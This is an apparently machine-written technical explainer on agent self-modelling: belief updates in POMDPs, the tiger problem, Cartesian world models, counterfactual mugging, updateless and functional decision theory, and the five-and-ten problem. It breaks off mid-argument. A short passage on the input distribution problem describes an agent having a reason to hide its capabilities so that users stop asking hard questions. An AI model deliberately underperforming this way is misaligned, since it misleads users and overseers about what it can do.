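# How artificial agents evaluate their own policies and state-estimation functions counterfactually

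## An agent's policy and state-estimation function, and how it can evaluate them

An artificial agent is a program or robot that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate software are examples. Two functions determine what an agent does. Its *state-estimation function* combines what the agent senses with its memory and returns a new internal state, often a belief about the current state of the world. Its *policy* takes that internal state and returns an action or a probability distribution over actions.

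An agent can act by running the two functions only on the inputs it receives, but to plan it must also work out what they would return for other inputs. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes a driverless car that slows down at a junction without signals to gather information about what the pedestrians intend. Slowing down takes time, and is worthwhile only if what the car senses would change what it does next. The planning software must therefore work out which belief the state-estimation function would return if a pedestrian stopped at the kerb, which belief it would return if the pedestrian stepped out, and which action the policy would select in each case, although only one of these cases will occur. *Counterfactual evaluation* is working out what a function would return for an input that did not occur, or what would follow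 if another function took its place. A *self-model* is any representation that an agent has of its own body, policy, sensing or state estimation.

Theories of agency often assume that an agent knows its own policy and state-estimation function well enough to evaluate them. Whether a real system does depends on how it represents these functions, how much computation it can spend on them, and whether the representation is accurate.

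### The loop of sensing, estimating and acting

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that cannot observe the state of the world directly. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra connected earlier work on POMDPs in operations research with artificial intelligence and divided the agent into a state estimator and a policy.

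Each turn of the loop begins when the agent receives an observation of the world's current state, usually with some error. The function from states of the world to observations is called the *sensing map*. The state-estimation function combines the observation with the agent's last action and previous belief to produce a new belief. The policy maps the new belief to an action, the action changes the world (or leaves it as it was), and the next turn begins. In a formalism known as Cartesian world models, the four maps in this loop are called observe, orient, decide and execute.

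A belief, in the technical sense used here, is a list of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in. An agent that stored only the most probable state could not tell a near-certainty from a guess, and so could not tell when to stop and gather information. If the agent computes its belief correctly, the list contains everything in the history of actions and observations that bears on the present state, so the agent can discard the history.

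The rule for computing the new belief comes from Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) = [ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] ÷ P(o | b, a)

Here b is the old belief, and b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. The agent has just taken action a and received observation o, and b′(s′) is the new probability that the world is now in state s′. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′, and Σₛ sums over every state s the world might have been in before the action. O(o | s′, a), the sensing map in probabilistic form, is the probability of observing o if the world is now in s′. The denominator, P(o | b, a), is the overall probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

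The calculation has a prediction stage (the sum over T) and a correction stage (the multiplication by O). Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate both with a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three squares look alike. It starts with a belief of one third for each of those three and moves east, an action that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45, because the movement shifted probability eastwards and not seeing the goal ruled out the third square.

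Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the belief matches the true probabilities because the state estimator uses a correct model of the world (T) and of the observations (O). If O is wrong, the agent's probabilities will still add up to one, but they may be inaccurate.

Not every agent stores probabilities. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, define an agent more generally as a set of internal states with a readout function, which maps a state to an action, and an update function, which maps a state and sensor input to a new state. These correspond to the policy and the state-estimation function, but the definition does not include beliefs. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial. They stress that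 this interpretation is the observer's. An agent may therefore have a good state-estimation function but no representation of it that the agent could consult.

### Three counterfactual questions

It helps to separate three questions that an agent might need to answer about itself, because they call for different kinds of knowledge.

One counterfactual question about a policy or state-estimation function is what the same function would return on a different input. A system that can run its own function on a made-up input can answer this without knowing anything about the world. This is *self-simulation*, which means running all or part of one's own decision procedure on a hypothetical input to find out what one would do.

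An agent can also ask what would follow if it had a different policy or state-estimation function. To answer, it has to predict a course of events. A different policy produces different actions, which lead to different states and observations, and the observations feed back into the policy. The agent therefore needs a model of its environment as well as a description of the substitute function.

The question *What would my sensors have shown in another world?* concerns the sensing map, which lies partly outside the agent. A robot can have complete access to its own software and still not know how often its microphone gives a false reading. The belief update depends on the answer at every step, because it needs O(o | s′, a) for every state the world might be in, and only one of those is the actual state.

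### The tiger problem

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues that has since become a standard test, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening also gives the agent a report, "left" or "right", that correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

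With no information, opening either door is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction stage changes nothing and only the correction matters:

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The agent is probably right about the tiger and should still leave the door shut. If it listens again and hears "left" a second time, the belief becomes

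b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about +6.7. The two rounds of listening have cost 2, which leaves a gain of about 4.7. If the second report contradicts the first, the belief returns to 0.5.

For an agent that plays indefinitely and discounts later rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. A third report in agreement would raise the value of opening to +9.4, but the game restarts after each opening, so an agent that waits longer collects its rewards less often. To follow this policy, the agent can replace its belief with a counter that goes up for each "left" and down for each "right". But the counter doesn't record that the reports are 85% accurate. The designers used that figure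 to derive the rule, and an agent given only the rule could not work out what to do if its hearing were worse.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) gave the same problem to GPT-4o, by now an old language model. In each of 40 episodes, the model opened a door after a single report. It avoided the tiger in 32 of them, for an average return of −12. Asking the model to keep a running summary of its beliefs in words changed nothing. When a separate program computed the exact belief and passed it to the model as a probability, the model listened an average of 1.45 times per episode and avoided the tiger 95% of the time. Opening a door is worthwhile only after two agreeing reports, so the model must sometimes still have opened one too early. The experiment is small and lacks an obvious comparison, a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step, so it is weak evidence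 about what newer models do unaided. It does show that a model can have an accurate belief without having a policy that uses it well.

### Planning as self-evaluation in advance

The value of listening is not visible in the payoffs, where listening appears only as a cost of 1. It comes entirely from what the agent would believe and do afterwards. Take an agent with three moves left, no discounting, and one report of "left" already on the way. To decide whether to listen again after that report, it has to work through both reports it might hear next:

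- The second report would be "left" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. The state-estimation function would then return 0.97, and the policy would open the right-hand door, which is worth about +6.7.
- The second report would be "right" with probability 0.255. The state-estimation function would return 0.5, and the policy would spend the last move listening, at a cost of 1.

Listening a second time is therefore worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about +3.7, against −6.5 for opening at once. By symmetry the sum is the same if the first report is "right". Subtract the cost of the first round of listening, and the whole plan is worth about +2.7 at the outset. In general form, the value of taking action a with belief b is

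Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, Σₒ adds up over every observation the agent might receive, and b′ is the belief that the agent's own state-estimation function would return after that observation. V(b′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on.

V(b′) assumes that the agent will keep using the same state-estimation function and that its later choices will be the best available, so the planner never has to predict the policy separately. Both assumptions hold for an agent that repeats the same calculation without error at each step, but they fail for one whose later behaviour departs from the plan. If the tiger agent would open a door after one report, as GPT-4o did, then listening first is worth −1 − 6.5 = −7.5, not counting anything after the restart,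 and a planner that values it at +2.7 has misjudged its own policy.

The cost of this self-evaluation grows quickly. A planner can lay the possibilities out as a tree, which in the account given in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where it must consider every observation that could follow. Each further step multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of observations. At depth t the tree has

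(actions × observations)ᵗ

branches, as Lauri and colleagues set out. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so the count is 6 at depth one, 36 at depth two and about 60 million at depth ten. A robot with a camera has vastly more than two possible observations.

Comparing whole policies is harder. A complete conditional plan for the tiger problem names a first action and then a sub-plan for each of the two reports. There are 3 such plans for one move, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of them are not the best plan for any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the two-move plans are, and algorithms that discard the others early save a lot of computation. No such method removes the difficulty in general. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any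 problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory) and that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited.

Practical planners therefore sample possible futures. The POMCP algorithm, which Lauri and colleagues describe, draws possible states from the current belief and simulates what would happen from each, concentrating on the branches that look promising. A related method, DESPOT, fixes a limited number of random scenarios in advance and examines only the observations that arise in them, so the tree no longer multiplies by the number of possible observations at each level. Both need only a simulator that generates plausible next states, observations and rewards. The resulting plan covers only the sampled futures, which may not include a rare observation with serious consequences.

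### When the agent is wrong about its own sensing

All of the sums so far assume that the agent knows its hearing is 85% accurate. Suppose the true figure is 60% and the agent still uses 85%. Its state-estimation function works exactly as before and returns 0.97 after two agreeing reports. The correct probability is

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

and opening the door is worth 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 100, or about −24.

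| Reports heard, all in agreement | Belief at 85% accuracy | Value of opening | Correct belief at 60% accuracy | Value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| One | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.60 | −34 |
| Two | 0.97 | +6.7 | 0.69 | −23.8 |
| Three | 0.99 | +9.4 | 0.77 | −15.1 |

The agent values the three-move plan at +2.7, but the plan's actual expected payoff is about −14.9. At 60% accuracy, one side would need a lead of six reports before opening the other door had a positive expected payoff. Kaelbling and colleagues give a similar result for an agent that knows how accurate its reports are. At 65% accuracy, the best policy is to wait until one side leads by five.

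The agent predicts its own outputs perfectly. It computes that two reports of "left" would lead it to a belief of 0.97 and to the right-hand door, and they do. But it is wrong about what its sensors would have reported had the tiger been elsewhere. It could not find this error by inspecting its own code, because the code contains the wrong number.

A theorem in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) bounds how much performance a controller loses when it updates its beliefs with an incorrect model. The bound holds under certain conditions on the true system and depends on the errors in the model and in the initial belief. Repeating the wrong update adds only terms of the same order as the model error, so small errors cannot build up without limit. But a bound proportional to the error can still be large when the stakes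 are high, as in the tiger problem, where opening the right door earns 110 points more than opening the wrong one.

Two agents that learn their state-estimation functions from experience can behave almost identically under the conditions they trained in and still contain different functions, so good behaviour is weak evidence about what either would do with other sensors. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of neural network on several tasks, including tiger problems. One kind learned from reward alone. The other had a separate part that learned to predict the next observation and reward, and its policy used that part's output. On the easier tiger problems, both kinds came close to the best possible return. Kuo and colleagues then tested whether each network's internal states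 could stand in for exact Bayesian beliefs, and the other way round. The networks trained on reward alone matched clearly less well. In a version where the tiger moves between doors, networks trained with 70% hearing accuracy and tested with 80% had an average return of about −16 with the predictive part and about −26 without it.

### Where the self-knowledge comes from

An agent can come by knowledge of its own functions in three ways.

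The designer can build this knowledge in. The agent in the standard tiger problem has the 85% figure because someone put it there, and most POMDP planners start from a model that an expert wrote or engineers fitted beforehand. The agent doesn't have to do anything to obtain built-in knowledge, but that knowledge becomes outdated without warning when a sensor wears out or the software changes.

Alternatively, the agent can compute the answer from its own code. A planner does this whenever it runs its state-estimation function on a report that has not arrived. The result is exact if the planner runs the same code that it will later run on actual reports, but the planning tree grows. Self-reference is a further difficulty when a procedure examines itself, because the program is then reasoning about its own source code.

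The agent can also learn from its own record. Lauri and colleagues describe an indoor navigation robot, built by Koenig and Simmons, that starts with approximate models of its map, sensors and motors and corrects them using the sequences of actions and observations it accumulates while working. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the agent receives no transition or observation model and has to learn both from experience. The tiger agent with poor hearing could do something similar. Two consecutive reports about the same tiger should disagree 25.5% of the time at 85% accuracy and 48% of the time at 60% accuracy, so the agent could detect the problem from a hundred pairs without opening a door. But it would have to open doors to learn whether its hearing is right 60% or 40% of the time, because both produce the same rate of disagreement. Records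 in general have this weakness, because counterfactual questions are often about situations the agent has not been in.

Philosophers mean something slightly different by "introspection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. People cannot learn by introspection alone how they will feel if their candidate loses an election. *Self-prediction* means stating in advance what one will or would do, by whatever method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, reserving "introspection" for a model's access to its internal states and preferring "self-modeling" or "self-simulation" for claims of the form "given this scenario, I would respond like that".

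A separate question is whether an agent knows itself better than others could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This advantage is *privileged access*. A tiger agent that learns about its hearing from a log of past reports lacks it, because anyone with the log could draw the same conclusion. An agent that runs its own state-estimation function on an imagined report also lacks it if an engineer with a copy of the code can run the function with the same amount of computation.

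## Choosing a whole decision function: Cartesian world models and counterfactual mugging

The tiger agent of the previous section chooses one action at a time. An agent could instead predict the consequences of each whole policy it could have and adopt the best one. To do this, it needs a world model in which its policy can be replaced. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a LessWrong post, describes such a model.

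### Four types and four maps

The framework assumes a *Cartesian boundary*, a sharp line between an agent and its environment. Environmental states lie outside the boundary and internal states lie inside. Observations cross it inwards and actions outwards. Four maps connect these four types. *Observe* is the sensing map, *orient* is the state-estimation function and *decide* is the policy. *Execute* takes an environmental state and an action and returns the next environmental state.

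A Cartesian world model contains the four types and every map except decide. It is a POMDP without the reward and discount factor, but with internal states, which do not have to be beliefs. The simplest agent in the post, "twitch-bot", has no sensors or memory, so it has only one internal state. It can either twitch or not twitch, so it has two possible decide functions.

Most agents in decision theory choose the action with the best expected consequences. A *structural* agent chooses a decide function, and then does whatever that function returns for its current internal state:

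decide* = argmax U(C + decide), over all functions from internal states to actions

a = decide*(i)

Here C is the world model, C + decide is the same model with a policy filled in, U is the agent's utility function, i is its current internal state and a is the action it takes. How an agent chooses is separate from what it values. A structural agent might value having a certain decide function for its own sake, or it might value the number of paperclips in the world. If it values paperclips, it runs C + decide forward and adds up the discounted value of the resulting environmental states.

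The number of candidate decide functions is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of internal states. Suppose the tiger agent's memory distinguishes only four situations: no reports yet, more reports of "left", more reports of "right", and a tie. It can assign any of three actions to each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 candidates. With 20 bits of memory, it would have about a million internal states, and the number of candidates would have half a million digits.

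Often, the payoff in each internal state depends only on the action the agent takes there. The agent can then pick the best action for each state separately, which takes 12 evaluations instead of 81 and gives the same answer. According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an agent that chooses functions for their consequences behaves identically to one that chooses actions, as long as the model includes only the causal effects of its actions. The two agents behave differently when something in the world responds to what `decide` *would* return in a state the agent is not in.

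### Conditioning on the world, on observations or on memory

Some agents have goals that depend on what they find. A value learner, for example, watches a person, infers what the person wants, and then pursues it. In this framework, such agents are *conditional*, and their goals can depend on the state of the environment, an observation or an internal state. In each case, the agent has access only to its internal state, and must infer any observation or environmental state from it. The three kinds of agent can therefore behave identically, and differ only in what they would do if the observe or orient function were different.

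Take a robot that makes hot drinks. A resident who wants tea puts out a green card, and one who wants coffee puts out a red card. A green card puts the robot in internal state 1 and a red card puts it in internal state 2. Consider three versions of the robot:

- The first conditions on the environment. Its rule is to make whatever the resident wants.
- The second conditions on the observation. It makes tea for a green card and coffee for a red one.
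- The third conditions on its internal state. It makes tea in state 1 and coffee in state 2.

Now put each robot in state 1 and change one map at a time, assuming that the robot knows about the change.

| The robot conditions on | Original maps | Card colours swapped (observe) | Internal states swapped (orient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Tea | Coffee | Coffee |
| The observation | Tea | Tea | Coffee |
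| The internal state | Tea | Tea | Tea |

If the card colours are swapped, state 1 still means a green card, but a green card now means that the resident wants coffee, and only the first robot responds to this change. If the internal states are swapped instead, state 1 means a red card, and the first two robots make coffee.

An observer could not tell the robots apart by watching them under the original maps. The robots also need different amounts of self-knowledge. The first has to know both maps, and if it is wrong about *observe*, it will make the wrong drink with full confidence, like the tiger agent that overrates its hearing. The third needs to know neither map, but it keeps serving tea to people who want coffee.

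### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a game in which an agent's payoff depends on its policy at an observation it never makes. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of the game when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

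Only one entry in the decide function matters, the action it returns on being asked. Viewed from before the toss, the two policies are worth

- pay when asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- refuse when asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

The agent evaluates its own policy counterfactually when it computes the heads term, ½ × 10,000. In that branch nobody asks it for anything, so it never observes "Omega wants $100". It still has to work out what `decide` would return for that observation, because the payoff depends on the answer. Omega has to work out the same thing from outside the agent.

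An agent that updates its beliefs before it chooses gives this term no weight. When it hears the request, it concludes that the coin landed tails and sets the probability of heads to zero. Paying is then worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses, even if it knows what it would have done in every case. Comparing functions instead of actions at this point doesn't help, because the function "pay when asked" is also worth −100 once heads is ruled out. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the general point that an agent acts as it would have committed itself to act only if it both chooses its decision rule instead of its action and stops conditioning on what it has observed.

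The refusing agent disagrees with its earlier self. If it had known about the game in advance, it would have wanted to bind itself, for instance with a contract (Nesov's example) under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses. Both standard theories of rational choice lead to this conflict. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best causal effects, and *evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following either theory refuse Omega when asked, although they would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

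The same structure appears without Omega in a card game from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if Bob can work out that she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she would have lost a whole dollar with a high one. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, and never showing any costs 25. Alice therefore does better overall if she hides a low card, accepting a loss of 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost with a high one.

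### Updateless and functional decision theory

Five months after Nesov's post, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the approach that became *updateless decision theory*. Dai treats the agent as a program S that receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. The world is a larger program that calls S, perhaps in several places. S works out how the world program would run for each output it could return for this input, and picks the output whose results it prefers. It never uses what it has seen to set a probability to zero.

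Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a program of a few lines, with the sides of the coin swapped and $100 in the agent's account at the start. If S pays when asked, the account ends at $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the account holds $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. If Omega is fallible but equally accurate for payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%.

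The first version of the theory chose an output for the input at hand, and this turned out to be too narrow. Imagine two copies of a program in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own room number, and the two of them win if one answers A and the other answers B. A copy that considers only the answer for its own number has no way to choose, because the right answer depends on what it would say in the other room. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states its rule as follows, with the letters changed here to avoid a clash:

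f* = argmax Σₕ M(f, h) U(h)

Here f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, h is a possible history of the world programs, U(h) is its utility, and M(f, h) is the probability that h would occur if the agent implemented f. The agent can compute f* before it receives any input, then just look up f*(x) when input x arrives. The room game has four mappings, two of which win, so the copies succeed as long as they break the tie in the same way.

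This is the structural agent's formula with one addition, the function M. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it would work.

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed from similar ideas, tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Anything else that computes the same function will return the same output, as two working calculators will for the same sum. If a predictor contains an accurate model of the agent, the agent should reason as though its choice settles the prediction too. MacDermott and colleagues express the contrast with causal decision theory in two formulas:

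- causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(action), observations]
- functional decision theory maximises E[U | do(decision rule)]

E[U | …] is expected utility, and "do" means that the agent imagines intervening to set the item in brackets while leaving everything upstream of it unchanged. The second formula has no term for observations.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent sees two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it is empty. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, because the agent can already see what they contain. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that agents who do so win about $11,000 on average, because they nearly always find the second box empty. Agents who would leave the $1,000 when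 the second box is full average $990,010.

### Where the framework runs out

In a Cartesian world model, decide is the only map the agent controls. A structural agent that cared about its own observe or orient map would therefore get the same utility from all 81 of its candidate functions. Real agents do change these maps, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* lists ways to improve them, such as cleaning a camera lens or acquiring more memory. A modeller can treat the lens as part of the environment, so that cleaning it changes the environmental state and observe remains the same function. This is harder with memory, which is on the agent's side of the boundary.

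A further difficulty is the *input distribution problem*. If an agent's utility depends on how closely its decide function matches some ideal, such as the answers a well-advised human would give, the agent needs to know how much weight to give each input, because few functions match the ideal on every input. The natural weight is how often the input occurs. But that frequency may depend on the agent's policy, as when people ask a search engine the questions they expect it to be able to answer.

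An agent that gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right scores 79.5% if its users ask equal numbers of each. If it failed every hard question, its users would stop asking them and it would score 99%. An agent that takes this into account when choosing its whole decide function has a reason to hide what it can do.

One way to avoid the problem is to score the function by its worst mismatch on any input, which requires no weights. The post instead proposes conditional agents that treat whatever they condition on as certain. Such an agent takes the most probable state and ignores the rest, so it has less reason to influence which inputs arrive. But an agent that treated the tiger's most probable location as certain would open a door after one report, which is too soon. It would also refuse to pay Omega, because taking the input as given removes the heads branch from the calculation.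 The remedy is also incomplete, since a policy can still affect which state is most probable.

The framework's largest gap is in how it handles predictors. Its execute function depends only on the environmental state and the action, but Omega's payment on heads depends on the decide function itself, including what it outputs on tails. If only the decide function were replaced and the rest of the model stayed the same, the payment on heads would be some fixed x whatever the policy. Paying would then be worth ½x − 50 and refusing ½x, so even an agent that chose its whole policy before the toss would refuse. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* says that its construction omits such effects and calls including them an open problem. For that reason it labels updateless decision theory a "pseudo-example" of a structural agent.

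To value a candidate function correctly, the agent must imagine that everyone who has modelled its actual function would predict the candidate's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a variant in which the agent only imagines running a different function and lets the predictor respond to it. The predictor has modelled the function that the agent actually runs, which is the one comparing the candidates. The agent must therefore ask what would be true if a fixed algorithm returned something other than what it does return, which is like asking what would be true if 2 + 2 were 5. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

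In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss two attempts to formalise these "logical counterfactuals" and regard neither as fully satisfactory. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's, which is enough to represent the Newcomb problems. They add that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent would learn from observation or experiment where the logical arrows belong. The same gap produces the five-and-ten problem when a program tries to prove what would follow from each of its own actions.

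### Should the agent pay?

Nesov himself wrote that paying seems absurd from the agent's position. The coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and by stipulation the agent will never meet Omega again. Defenders of paying answer that agents who would pay do better on average. The philosopher Schwarz, in his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, does not accept that this settles what is rational. He argues that in the game with transparent boxes, it is rational to take both because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take only one leave as millionaires.

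The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Payers average 4,950 more than refusers across everyone who plays Omega's game, but 100 less among those whom Omega has asked for money. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, observes that writers on decision theory often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and that decades of debate about predictor problems have produced no consensus.

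Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had. They would call a procedure "rational" only if it recommends its own continued use, which causal decision theory does not. Some causal decision theorists, among them Burgess and Joyce, reply that it is not irrational to want to be bound beforehand and free afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein argue more formally that an agent that compares whole policies can never do worse, by its own initial probabilities, than one that updates, because the updating agent's policy is always among the candidates. This is correct, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that those probabilities became irrelevant when the coin landed.

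Some defenders of paying use a symmetrical game in which paying involves no sacrifice, but this game supports paying in the original less than it seems to. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Payers always finish with $9,900 and refusers with nothing. An agent that knows it will treat heads and tails alike can see that its choice now determines what it would have done on the other side, so it has a reason to pay even if it cares only about what actually happens.

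A commenter on Nesov's post objected that one could just as well imagine "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of playing Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Other commenters replied that a being who rewards payers is just as conceivable as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out and the choice depends on Omega's offer alone. This seems right for an agent with no particular evidence about either being, but it also implies that the right policy depends on the agent's prior probabilities.

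Those starting probabilities are the part of the argument for paying that is hardest to defend. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the calculation's probabilities of one half come from, given that the agent hears of the game only after the toss. Paying is the better policy whenever the agent's initial probability of heads is above about 1%, so the figure need not be one half. Suppose that Omega uses the parity of some distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that had not yet computed the digit would put the probability at one half and adopt the policy of paying. An agent with a faster processor might have known the digit from the start, and would then see no branch in which it could win.

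An updateless agent thus has to judge its policy from some earlier state of knowledge, and the theory does not specify which. Demski and Garrabrant list extending updatelessness to logical and mathematical facts as an open problem in decision theory. They also point out that the approach makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. A real agent must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions.

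## Programs that reason about their own source code: the five-and-ten problem

The difficulty with logical counterfactuals is clearest when an agent has its complete source code and can prove theorems about it. Even with this exact self-model, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 may prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and so take the $5.

### How a program can contain its own code

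A program cannot store its own text simply by including a copy, because the copy would have to include another copy, and so on. The *quine* construction, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids this by using one piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as data. In English, it looks like this:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

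Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line, including the quotation. A program can reconstruct its own source code in the same way, keep the text in memory without printing it, and then run it or search for proofs about it.

Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, makes this general. Take any computable procedure F that has two inputs, the text of a program and some data x. There is always a program e such that

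e(x) = F(e, x) for every x

A programmer can therefore write any procedure as if it had access to its own source code, and a program that behaves this way exists. Two programs can also contain each other's code.

### The limits of self-simulation

An agent that tries to predict its own action by running its source code on its current input will never get an answer, because each copy begins by starting another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note the same problem for two programs that simulate each other in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a solution in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating anything. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average.

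An agent can simulate itself on a different input, as long as that run does not lead back to the present one. Each simulation requires a full run of the agent's code. If a program runs itself on every number from 0 to n − 1 before answering for n, it takes 2ⁿ runs in total, or about a million for n = 20. Storing earlier answers would cut this to 21 runs.

Some programs cannot correctly predict their own actions. Suppose that an agent runs a prediction routine on its own source code and then does the opposite, taking the 10 if the routine returns 5 and the 5 if it returns 10. Either answer is wrong, so a routine that is never wrong can never return an answer, however fast the computer. This is a *diagonal argument*, like the one Alan Turing used to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An outsider can predict this agent perfectly by running a copy of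 it to the end, and so can know something about the agent that the agent cannot.

The problem changes again if the predictor tells the agent its prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no announcement can be correct if the agent always does the opposite. If the agent always does as predicted, either announcement would be correct, and the predictor can control the agent by choosing between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) deals with the general case, in which people act on a predictor's answer. An answer p is self-consistent if the event has probability p once people have read that answer, and there are usually several such answers. Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't help, because somebody does read it, and the prediction is then about a situation that doesn't occur.

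### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant set out the problem with two programs, each of which contains the other's code. The universe program runs the agent and pays it whatever amount it returns, 5 or 10. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If its time runs out first, it takes the 10. Since the 10 really does pay more, one would expect the search to fail. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, because it can prove this statement, called S below:

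S: If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0.

In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If the agent takes the 5, "I take the 10" is false, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true. If the agent proves S, it takes the 5, and taking the 5 makes S true.

That circle does not yet amount to a proof. What closes it is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a proof system can prove, of some statement, "if this statement is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

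□(□P → P) → □P

One might expect a reliable system to endorse "if it is provable, it is true" for every statement. Löb's theorem means that a consistent system can do so only for the statements it can prove anyway. The agent's reasoning now runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, or another proof in which x is greater than y, and takes the 5.
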